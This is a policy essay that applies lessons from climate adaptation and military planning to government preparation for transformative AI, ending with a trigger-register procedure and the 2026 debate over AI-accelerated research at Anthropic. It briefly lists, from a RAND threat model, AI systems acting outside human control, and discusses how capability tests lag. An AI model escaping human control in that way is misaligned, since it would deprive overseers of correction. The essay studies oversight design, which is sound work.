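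RCP8.5 is the clearest case of a planning weight turning into a belief. Modellers had a good reason to spend a lot of computer time on it, but people who saw how often it appeared took that as evidence that it was likely. Suppose a higher sea wall is worth building now only if a future that hot has more than a 20% chance, and the true chance is 5%. An engineer can correctly use the scenario to check that the wall could be raised later, but one who treats it as the expected future builds the higher wall now and wastes money. To some extent, people have already treated *AI 2027* the same way. An AI ministry that runs most of its exercises on fast scenarios should expect its staff to start believing them unless it states a probability for each scenario or says plainly that it has not assigned one.

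### Cutting emissions before the danger is certain

Economists have also asked how far governments should cut emissions before they know how bad climate change will be. Governments face a similar choice on AI, since acting early may prove unnecessary and waiting may prove very expensive.

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (James Hammitt, Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger, 1992) compared two policies for the following ten years. The moderate policy relied on energy efficiency, while the aggressive one also began switching away from fossil fuels. After ten years, governments would know more and could choose the cheapest way to keep warming below a chosen limit. Starting with the moderate policy was usually cheaper, and the aggressive one was better mainly if the climate turned out to be highly sensitive to greenhouse gases or the limit was strict.

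Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade (1997) argued more strongly for early action in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, and gave more attention to how slowly energy systems change. Power stations, buildings and roads last for decades, so a government that learns late that it needs deep cuts has to scrap equipment that still works. They found that it was economically prudent to start cutting emissions at once if there was a significant chance that atmospheric carbon dioxide would have to stay below about twice its pre-industrial level.

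An invented example shows how inertia does this. A country's power stations last 40 years, so 2.5% of them wear out each year. In 2040 the country will learn whether half the fleet must be clean by 2050. For each percentage point of the fleet, replacing worn-out stations with clean ones costs an extra 1 unit, while replacing stations that still work costs 6.

- **If it starts in 2030**, a quarter of the fleet is clean by 2040, at a cost of 25. If the strict limit applies, it pays another 25 over the next decade.
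- **If it waits until 2040**, it pays nothing without the limit. With the limit, it replaces a quarter of the fleet as it wears out, for 25, and another quarter early, for 150.

If q is the chance of the strict limit, starting early is cheaper when 25 + 25q is less than 175q, or when q is above 16.7%. If power stations lasted only 20 years, half the fleet would wear out between 2040 and 2050 anyway, and starting early would gain nothing at any probability. The case for acting at a one-in-six chance comes entirely from the lead time and the cost of rushing. The calculation already includes both, so the strict limit needs no extra weight.

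In *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty* (2017), Armon Rezai and Frederick van der Ploeg set carbon prices using maximin and minimax regret, which need no probabilities, because climate models disagree. Their later paper, *The agnostic's response to climate deniers* (2019), adds the extreme case in which emissions cause no warming. If policymakers give that case a 10% chance, the best carbon price for 2020 falls only from $21 to $19 a ton when they discount the future heavily, and from $91 to $84 when they discount it lightly. Maximin and minimax regret also support an ambitious policy. All three rules agree because an unnecessary carbon price does limited harm, while leaving carbon unpriced does a great deal if the scientists are right. The discount rate matters far more here than the decision rule, since it changes the price about fourfold. In the invented AI example the rules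 disagree, because early specific action is expensive when progress stays ordinary.

### Preparing for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild for its latitude. A collapse would cool the region severely. In its 2021 assessment, the UN's climate panel had medium confidence that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100, although some later studies are less reassuring. A collapse is the climate scenario most like transformative AI because its probability is disputed, its effects would be very large and it might come with little warning.

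Iceland has gone furthest in treating the possible collapse as a matter for government. In 2025 it brought the risk before its National Security Council as a threat to the country's existence, and ministries began to examine how a collapse would affect energy, food, infrastructure and shipping. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £81 million over five years on early warning of climate tipping points, including those in the ocean currents south of Greenland.

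These measures are early and fairly specific, but nearly all of them improve knowledge or readiness. Neither government has begun rebuilding ports or heating systems for a colder climate. That fits the real options example, in which a low probability justified building capacity but not early specific action. Whether these measures are enough depends on whether a clear signal appears a decade or more before the currents fail, which oceanographers can't yet promise.

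### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

An AI planner can use the Thames method almost unchanged to find decision dates, and can treat drafted laws and trained staff much as the Environment Agency treats land. But the method depends on knowing roughly how high the sea can rise. Scientists used physics and the record of past climates to lower the extreme case, but nobody can yet put a similar upper limit on AI progress over ten years.

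London's signposts also change more slowly and are easier to read. The sea there rises by a few millimetres a year, and the Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and its plan every ten. AI forecasts moved sharply within a month after METR's assessment of Anthropic. An AI plan therefore needs reviews every few months, and some of its triggers should start action automatically, because a year-long review could take up all the warning time.

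The sea also does not respond to what planners do. Rotterdam gains nothing if London delays its barrier, and no one profits from reaching a higher water level first. Emission cuts are closer to AI, since each country would like the others to pay for them, but a country does not gain a permanent advantage over its rivals by burning more coal. In a race like the one Tan models, the value of waiting that the Thames planners relied on can disappear. Competition also affects what gets measured and reported. The owner of a tide gauge does not lose money when the reading rises, but an AI company close to a regulatory trigger has a reason to test less or report late.

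## Defence planning: the likely threat and the dangerous one

Unlike the tides that London's barrier holds back, an enemy commander studies the other side's defences and attacks where they look weakest, so military planners can't prepare only for the attack they most expect. They have several ways of dividing effort between the likely threat and the dangerous one, and they have made serious mistakes by giving too much weight to each.

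### The main plan and its hedges

Before a US Army commander settles on a plan, intelligence officers use methods from the Army's *ATP 2-01.3* to work out what the enemy could do. They normally identify two courses of action. The most likely one best fits the enemy's aims, habits and position. The most dangerous one is whichever action that the enemy could carry out would most harm the commander's mission.

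The staff usually build the main plan around the most likely course and use the most dangerous one to test it. In a war game, they play through the operation move by move to find where the plan would fail. They add branches, which are prepared changes of plan for events they can foresee, and hold some troops back as a reserve. They also choose places to watch for early signs of the dangerous course. If the force could not survive that course, the commander can build the main plan around it instead.

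Suppose an enemy will probably take the main road to attack a town, but could come over a mountain pass instead. The commander puts most of the troops on the road, sends a patrol to the pass and keeps a reserve near the town. The enemy needs six hours to get from the pass to the town. The reserve needs one hour to confirm the patrol's report and four to get into position, so it is ready with an hour to spare. If the enemy needed only four hours, the reserve would be too late, and the commander would have to station troops by the pass before knowing whether the enemy would come that way.

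Here planners can take separate measures against the dangerous course without having to exaggerate its probability. That course has a large decision weight when they choose whether to keep a reserve, but very little when they choose how to defend the road.

A hedge helps only if it is still available when the planner needs it. In 1940 the French high command expected the main German attack to come through Belgium. The French Seventh Army had been part of the central reserve, but General Maurice Gamelin assigned it to advance to help the Dutch. The main attack came through the Ardennes. When Churchill asked in Paris on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none.

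### Assumption-Based Planning

Comparing enemy courses of action works for a battle next week, but is harder for plans that cover decades. Around 1990, as the Cold War ended, the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. Its planners had been extending current trends into the future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative that RAND developed for the Army, in which planners start from an existing plan and identify what has to be true for it to work.

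Planners begin by listing the plan's important assumptions, which are those that would force significant changes if false. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside allies, but this assumption was not important because it could have fought much the same way alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and if they had not been, its plans would have been in serious trouble.

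People rarely write down everything they assume, so Dewar and colleagues infer assumptions from the choices in a plan. If an army emphasises attack over defence, it must believe something about the world that makes attacking worthwhile. Wanting good soldiers reveals much less, because every army wants them. In the Army's draft concept for future war, the researchers found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. Of the examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

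The planners then ask how each assumption could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers, even if the failure is unlikely. Dewar and colleagues warn that people underestimate how quickly technology can change, and that experts may see a change coming but think it has nothing to do with them. By their account, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity and lost their dominance of the market to the Japanese.

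For each assumption that could fail, planners define three things:

- **Signposts** are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less secure. They need to be unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake.
- **Shaping actions** make the failure less likely, or more likely if the organisation would welcome it.
- **Hedging actions** prepare the organisation for the failure in case it happens anyway.

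For the assumption about long-range weapons, a signpost might be a rival's successful test of a defence against them. Improving the weapons would be a shaping action, and training some units to fight without them would be a hedging action. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of an outdoor dinner. A morning forecast of rain is a signpost that may lead the hosts to postpone the dinner or move it indoors. They can't do much to shape the weather, but they can hedge by keeping the dining room free.

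To find hedges, planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and plan again for that world. They treat the failure as certain only for this exercise. They then look for steps they could take now to keep important options open in case the assumption does fail.

The method doesn't show how much to spend on each hedge. A list of 23 assumptions could suggest dozens of hedges, and planners still have to weigh the cost of each against the chance of needing it. There is also little evidence that the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does. They call it a success because Army planners found it useful, which is a fairly weak test.

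### Buying weapons for an unknown war

Defence ministries have to buy equipment long before they know which war they will fight. In the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mainly to fight two wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard opponents. Its 2001 strategy review adopted a "capabilities-based" approach, which focuses more on how an enemy might fight than on who it will be.

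Paul Davis of RAND gave the best-known account of capabilities-based planning in a 2002 report. Planners first work out which capabilities they need, such as halting an invading army. They test the options for each mission under many conditions, varying the warning time or the enemy's strength. Then they choose a portfolio of options that fits the budget. The method needs a budget, because without one planners could respond to uncertainty by asking for more of everything. In *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), Davis described the goal as forces that can take on new missions, adapt to new circumstances and withstand shocks. Mengesha and colleagues borrow the approach in their pilot on AI crises but leave out the budget.

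According to Loeb (2005), the Pentagon predicted its demand for precision-guided munitions from a few specific scenarios, and cost was not an integral part of the calculation. Planners therefore could not easily see the trade-offs between cost and effectiveness across different possible wars.

Robust decision making is one way to show those trade-offs. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied it to the mix of munitions that aircraft deliver. The study was a proof of concept and mainly found that the method could help make defence plans more robust. It did not test whether the resulting arsenal would perform better in a real war. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended this family of methods to the US Air Force.

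Buying a mix of weapons is an easy choice when the budget covers both the likely war and the dangerous one. In an invented example, an air force has $1 billion to spend on bombs at $50,000 each and long-range missiles at $1 million each. The likely war, against weak air defences, would take 10,000 bombs. The dangerous war, against strong defences, would take 500 missiles. Splitting the money equally covers both wars, while spending it all on bombs would buy 10,000 more than the likely war would take. But if the dangerous war took 800 missiles, the remaining money would buy only 4,000 bombs. The air force would then have to accept a shortage in one war or the other, and could not choose sensibly without some view of how likely each war was.

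### When Britain assumed there would be no war

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded ministers to restart the ten years each day, subject to an annual review. The cabinet abandoned this Ten Year Rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria, but added that the financial crisis still ruled out large new spending.

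The traditional account blames the rule for Britain's slow rearmament. Heavy guns and armour plate need specialised factories and skilled workers, and companies that get no orders for years close those factories or convert them. In 1927 Armstrong Whitworth, a major British arms manufacturer, had to merge its arms business with that of its rival Vickers. By the late 1930s the navy was ordering armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

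Later historians give the rule less of the blame. John Ferris argued in the *Historical Journal* in 1987 that the rule had little control over the services' policies in its first five years. The spending figures usually cited fit that view. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but almost nine-tenths of the fall had happened by 1921–22, largely because the wartime forces had been demobilised. David Edgerton argues in *Warfare State* (2006) that Britain remained a leading military power with a strong arms industry between the wars.

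Treaties limited Britain's battleship building more than the rule did. Britain had agreed with the other naval powers to start almost no new battleships before 1937. It began *King George V* on the first day of that year, and the ship was not ready until late 1940. To have it ready when war broke out in September 1939, Britain would have had to start by about the end of 1935, which the treaties prohibited.

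The revisionists are right that the rule was only one cause among several. It was also a better forecast than its reputation suggests. Its prediction that no great war would begin within ten years was correct until September 1929, and even when ministers dropped the rule, it was wrong by only two and a half years.

The daily renewal was a worse mistake than the original forecast. If rebuilding an arms industry takes eight years, a government that expects ten years of peace can safely wait two years before starting. But if the ten years start again each day, the government always appears to have two years to spare. Ministers could end the rule at an annual review, but they had not agreed in advance what evidence would lead them to end it.

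### When America treated 1% as certain

The journalist Ron Suskind described the opposite mistake in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In late 2001 American officials were investigating Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

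The response in that case was reasonable. The CIA's director flew to Pakistan to press its government, and the Pakistani authorities questioned the scientists. An investigation is such a small burden compared with a nuclear attack that a 1% chance justifies it without being treated as a certainty. The doctrine becomes dangerous when the response is as expensive and hard to reverse as an invasion. It is also no help when both choices carry a small risk of disaster. If an invasion had a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear attack, the government would have to treat that as certain too.

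The doctrine is only a partly convincing explanation for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though critics often cite it. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They were wrong, but leaders who believed them were not acting on a 1% chance. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), emphasises both the Bush administration's fear of another attack and its overconfidence in American power. The doctrine captures some of that fear, but it does not account for the mistaken intelligence.

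Britain in effect rounded the probability of a major war down to zero, while Cheney's rule would round a small probability up to 100%. In the invented AI example, a government that made the first mistake about transformative AI would wait, and one that made the second would take early, specific action.

| True probability of transformative AI | Extra expected loss from rounding down to zero | Extra expected loss from rounding up to certainty |
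|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 24.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 17.8 |
| 26.3% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 1.0 |

The extra loss is measured against the best option at the true probability. Rounding the probability up causes more extra loss than rounding it down if the true probability is below about 26%, and less if it is above. A planner therefore cannot decide which way to err from the memory of a disaster that nobody prepared for alone.

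### Can uncertainty become an excuse?

Advocates of capabilities-based planning and similar methods advise leaders not to rely on predictions. Michael Fitzsimmons argued in the journal *Survival* in 2006 that American defence planners had taken this advice too far. Leaders still have to make choices, and if their staff will not tell them which outcomes are more likely, they have little to base those choices on except worst cases and what they already believe. Nobody then has to defend those beliefs with evidence, and the people who carry out the decision may not understand the reasons for it.

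Supporters can reply that these methods bring such beliefs into the open. Dewar and colleagues similarly wrote in 1993 that listing a plan's assumptions shows where politics has entered it and gives dissenters a way to make their case. Some of the methods also take likelihood into account. In robust decision making, officials can compare a threshold with the evidence on probability at the end of the analysis, as in the Los Angeles port study.

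This is a good answer for planners who complete the analysis, but Fitzsimmons's criticism still applies to those who stop once they have said that anything could happen. Dewar and colleagues also let leaders choose which assumptions to drop when the list grows too long, so a leader can remove a belief they don't want to question. A rough probability range, such as 10–30%, would make that harder because colleagues could ask where it came from.

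The Pentagon's current AI strategy has this weakness. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, quotes a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not reliably do what their users intend. Hegseth may be right for some uses, such as processing supply orders, and wrong for others, such as choosing targets. The quoted passages do not give the probability or severity of either risk, so readers cannot check his claim.

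### How defence bodies are preparing for advanced AI

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND identified five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- It might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to have it a decisive advantage.
- It might change what makes countries powerful, and so shift the balance between them.
- It might help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction.
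- AI systems might start to act on their own, outside human control.
- The race to build AGI, or its arrival, might make war more likely.

Mitre also testified the following month at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). The list of five problems shows that AGI has no single most dangerous course. A country that hurries to build a wonder weapon before its rivals may make war more likely and leave itself less time to keep its systems under control. A hedge against one problem can therefore make another worse.

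RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which officials, researchers and company leaders spend two hours responding to an imaginary crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a run. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for help.

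In the six runs of that scenario, the government repeatedly needed a credible way to check technical claims, an established way of working with AI companies, rapid analysis of threats, and the ability to act quickly. Building these four capacities would also help in many lesser crises. But every scenario in the series is an AGI crisis, so the exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is or how much a government should spend on preparing for one. They do show where experienced people get stuck, which is a good reason to run them before a crisis.

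Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do its own planning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, required the defence secretary to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. Its members include 13 named office-holders, including its joint leaders, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and study how such systems might develop over several time horizons. It must also assess what adversaries might do with them and prepare defences. It has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified material. It closes at the end of 2027.

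These duties cover the dangerous cases well, and the several time horizons should discourage the committee from planning around a single date. But Congress did not ask which preparations would be wasted if AGI came late, and a planner needs to know that before choosing between building capacity and taking specific action early.

The committee may also lack the means to do its work. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on plans for the committee. As of 30 June, there was no public evidence that the committee existed, and apparently there was still none by early December, eight weeks before the deadline, although the Pentagon did not have to announce the committee. In June, an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of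 Representatives would have added a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon.

The offices that would support this work appear to be short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon's main AI office, whose head sits on the steering committee, is now called the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not mean that the Pentagon has such a system. The office's website now names only two of its leaders, and an anonymous source says several senior posts are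 empty (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Other deadlines in the same act look late compared with current forecasts. Basumallik and colleagues report that a separate Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. Shane Legg's latest estimate, from November 2026, is a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028.

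## Writing the result into an AI plan

Congress gave the Pentagon's committee a deadline but no method for deciding which preparations to begin. A ministry that wants such a method can assess its proposed measures one at a time and record the results in a register.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Estimate C, the extra loss from the measure if AI progress stays ordinary, and B, the loss it would prevent if transformative AI arrives. B should allow for the chance that the measure fails. The measure is worth taking when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, so its probability threshold is C/(B + C).
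2. Agree on a range for p over the period of the plan, and write down whose estimates set each end.
3. Sort the measure. If its threshold is below the whole range, do it now. Otherwise take only the cheap steps that shorten its lead time. If the remaining lead time is shorter than the likely warning, let the measure start on a trigger. If it is longer, keep preparing and set a date for the decision.
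4. Give each trigger a signpost, an official who must read it, and a legal right to the data.
5. Record the scenario's probability and its decision weight in separate columns.
6. Set a date on which the measure expires or ministers review it. Unlike the deadline in Britain's Ten Year Rule, it should not move forward by default.

The separate columns in the fifth step matter because the same probability can produce very different weights, and an official who sees only a weight could easily mistake it for a forecast. Suppose p is 30%. For a reporting rule with B at 10 and C at 0.5, transformative AI contributes +3.0 and ordinary progress −0.35, so transformative AI accounts for 90% of their combined size. For licensing, with B at 20 and C at 22, the terms are +6.0 and −15.4, and transformative AI accounts for 28%.

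The third step also shows which forecasts are worth commissioning: those that could move a measure to another class. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends testing strategies against scenarios before forecasting, partly to find the right questions to forecast.

### Five measures

The values of B and C in this table are invented. They use the same scale as the earlier example, in which being unprepared when transformative AI arrives counts as a loss of 100. Each row compares taking the measure with not taking it, except the licensing row, which compares licensing with building capacity alone. The lead times are rough, and the probability range for transformative AI within five years is 20–60%.

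| Measure | Lead time | C | B | Threshold | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3–12 months once signed | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | Do now |
| Government testing | 1–2 years | 1 | 12 | 8% | Do now |
| Independent audits | 18 months or more | 1.5 | 10 | 13% | Do now |
| Weight security against criminals | 1–2 years | 0.5 | 8 | 6% | Do now |
| Weight security against states | 3 years or more | 9 | 12 | 43% | Prepare, decide by a set date |
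| Licensing of large training runs | 3 years, or 1 with a drafted law | 22 | 20 | 52% | Start on a trigger |

Incident reporting is already law in two large states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If AI progress stays ordinary, the loss is some staff time at a few large companies.

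A reporting law's class depends on whether the reports would contain anything a government needs early. California's SB 53 defines an incident to include events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not a sudden speed-up in research, so its 15-day reporting rule would not have brought METR's finding to the state. The law also requires large developers to send regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries come closer to what a government needs, but the developers assess the risks themselves. A ministry copying these laws should add a regular report on the pace of research.

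Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. If AI progress stays ordinary, companies will pay fees and give outsiders access to trade secrets for little benefit.

The most important judgement is whether there will be enough competent auditors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic as 11 weeks of work by a small team, including about 15 interviews. At that rate, one team would need 55 weeks to examine five companies, even if it looked mainly at a single question, as METR did. Training auditors therefore has to start well before the legal duty takes effect. Even then, the first Illinois audits would come too late if AI arrived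 as early as in the fastest forecasts.

**Government testing** of frontier models has a weaker legal basis. British and American testers have mostly relied on agreements with companies, while the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Governments must pay for testers and computing time, but testing also finds hacking and biological risks in ordinary models, so little of the money is wasted if progress stays ordinary.

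Its class depends mainly on whether testers have access to models before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic published in December, identifies three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. An institute that tested only released models would have missed it.

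**Security of model weights** means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes five security levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states.

The decision depends on which thief the ministry plans for. Protection against criminals is worthwhile for most companies anyway, because it protects their property. Protection against a determined state may require new hardware and isolated data centres, and it slows researchers down. Most of that money and time is wasted if models stay ordinary. Waiting for a trigger would also leave protection too late, because data centres take just as long to build even if the rule is drafted in advance. A ministry can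 pay for designs and trials now and decide on the full standard by a set date, such as the end of 2027.

**Licensing of large training runs** is not in any of the three state laws. New York has opened registration for large developers, but a registered developer doesn't need permission to train a model. If progress stays ordinary, licensing delays useful products and protects the companies that already hold licences. As the real options example showed, whether to require licences now depends mainly on how likely a timely warning is. A government that has drafted the law and trained the staff can wait for that warning before it requires licences.

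Licensing also needs a workable definition of a large training run. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often far less. A licence based on 10^26 operations would have missed those models. Narayanan, who co-wrote the normal-technology argument, considers fully automated AI research a better target for regulation than computing power. That would cover the more worrying activity, but an inspector would find it harder to measure.

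People with different forecasts can use the same table. Someone who puts transformative AI at 10% would drop the audits and keep reporting, testing and basic security. Someone who puts it at 60% would include every measure, although licensing has only a small advantage at that probability and the estimates of C matter a lot.

### What happened when a signpost moved

Licensing can wait for a trigger only if someone notices in time that the signpost has changed. In 2026 one of the most important signposts, the speed of AI research at a leading company, passed or came close to a level the company had named in advance.

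Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

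| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | METR later judges it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
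| 5 November | METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to say so. At double speed, that is nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. The delay is partly unavoidable, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when people built the model. Anthropic's policy sensibly deals with this by also counting expected progress. But as Zinner points out, the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

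The best evidence was also private, because Anthropic had redacted most of it from METR's report to avoid helping other developers. Public data gave a weaker signal. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A ministry could not tell from this whether AI was speeding up research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

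Even the same company's account varied with the audience. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions are consistent with the same evidence, but a minister reading the public one would have had little idea how close the company was to a factor of 2.

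People also disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. After reading METR's November findings, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it now had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

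Narayanan objects that handing more tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since people still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. This is a good reason not to use AI's share of research tasks as the only trigger. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which is based on how quickly the models improved.

### Writing a trigger that works

The wording of a signpost can change its date by a year or more. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Growth in computing power contributes part of that progress and hasn't accelerated as much, so better methods have to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to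 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. A trigger written as "AI doubles researchers' productivity" would therefore be met far earlier than one written as "AI doubles the pace of progress".

A trigger should also include how sure officials need to be before they act. Suppose a first step, such as sending inspectors into the laboratories, causes a loss of 3 if the acceleration isn't real and prevents a loss of 12 if it is. The step is worth taking if the probability that the acceleration is real is above 3/15, or 20%. In July, the researchers answered "probably not" to the question "has Anthropic crossed the threshold?" Officials considering the first step would have needed to ask whether the probability was above 20%, because "probably not" could describe a probability on either side of that. Steps that cause a larger loss if the acceleration isn't real need stronger evidence, so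 one signpost can have several triggers.

Data access needs as much care as the level. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much of AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These would be useful signposts, but a company can withdraw what it offers voluntarily. A register entry might look like this:

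| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Signpost | Pace of capability gains, including unreleased models |
| Owner | Head of the government's AI testing institute |
| Data | Confidential quarterly results from each large developer, required by law and checked by an outside evaluator |
| First trigger | 20% chance that the pace has doubled: send inspectors and review every month |
| Second trigger | 60% chance that it has doubled because of AI: bring the drafted licensing law into force |
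| If data stop arriving | Treat the first trigger as met |
| Expiry | Two years after the licensing law takes effect, unless legislators renew it |

The second-to-last line removes the reward for reporting late. The government would also see the material Anthropic redacted but would not publish it, which addresses the company's worry about helping competitors. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route, in which Congress subpoenas the full METR report, but that would measure the signpost only once.

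### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a tested capability, which makes it a real option with the trigger written down in advance. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain protections work. People who disagree about when that capability will arrive can still agree to the promise, and it demands little of the developer if the capability never arrives.

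The "if" depends on a test, and tests can lag behind what models can do. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, takes one month to interpret the results and needs five more to install a safeguard. In the worst case, nine months pass between a model reaching the warning level and the safeguard working. The company sets the warning level twelve months of progress below the dangerous level, which leaves three months to spare. If the pace of progress then doubles, the model covers that distance in six months, and the safeguard is three months late. Safety margins therefore have to grow as progress speeds up.

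The tests are also becoming less effective. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test can also measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the staff survey was weak evidence, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that seemed to have come true by November.

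A newer proposal would measure progress at an earlier stage. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He values loss as a research tool because it can help forecast a model's strength, but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks that other measures would need to make up for. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit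 and still make its models much more capable.

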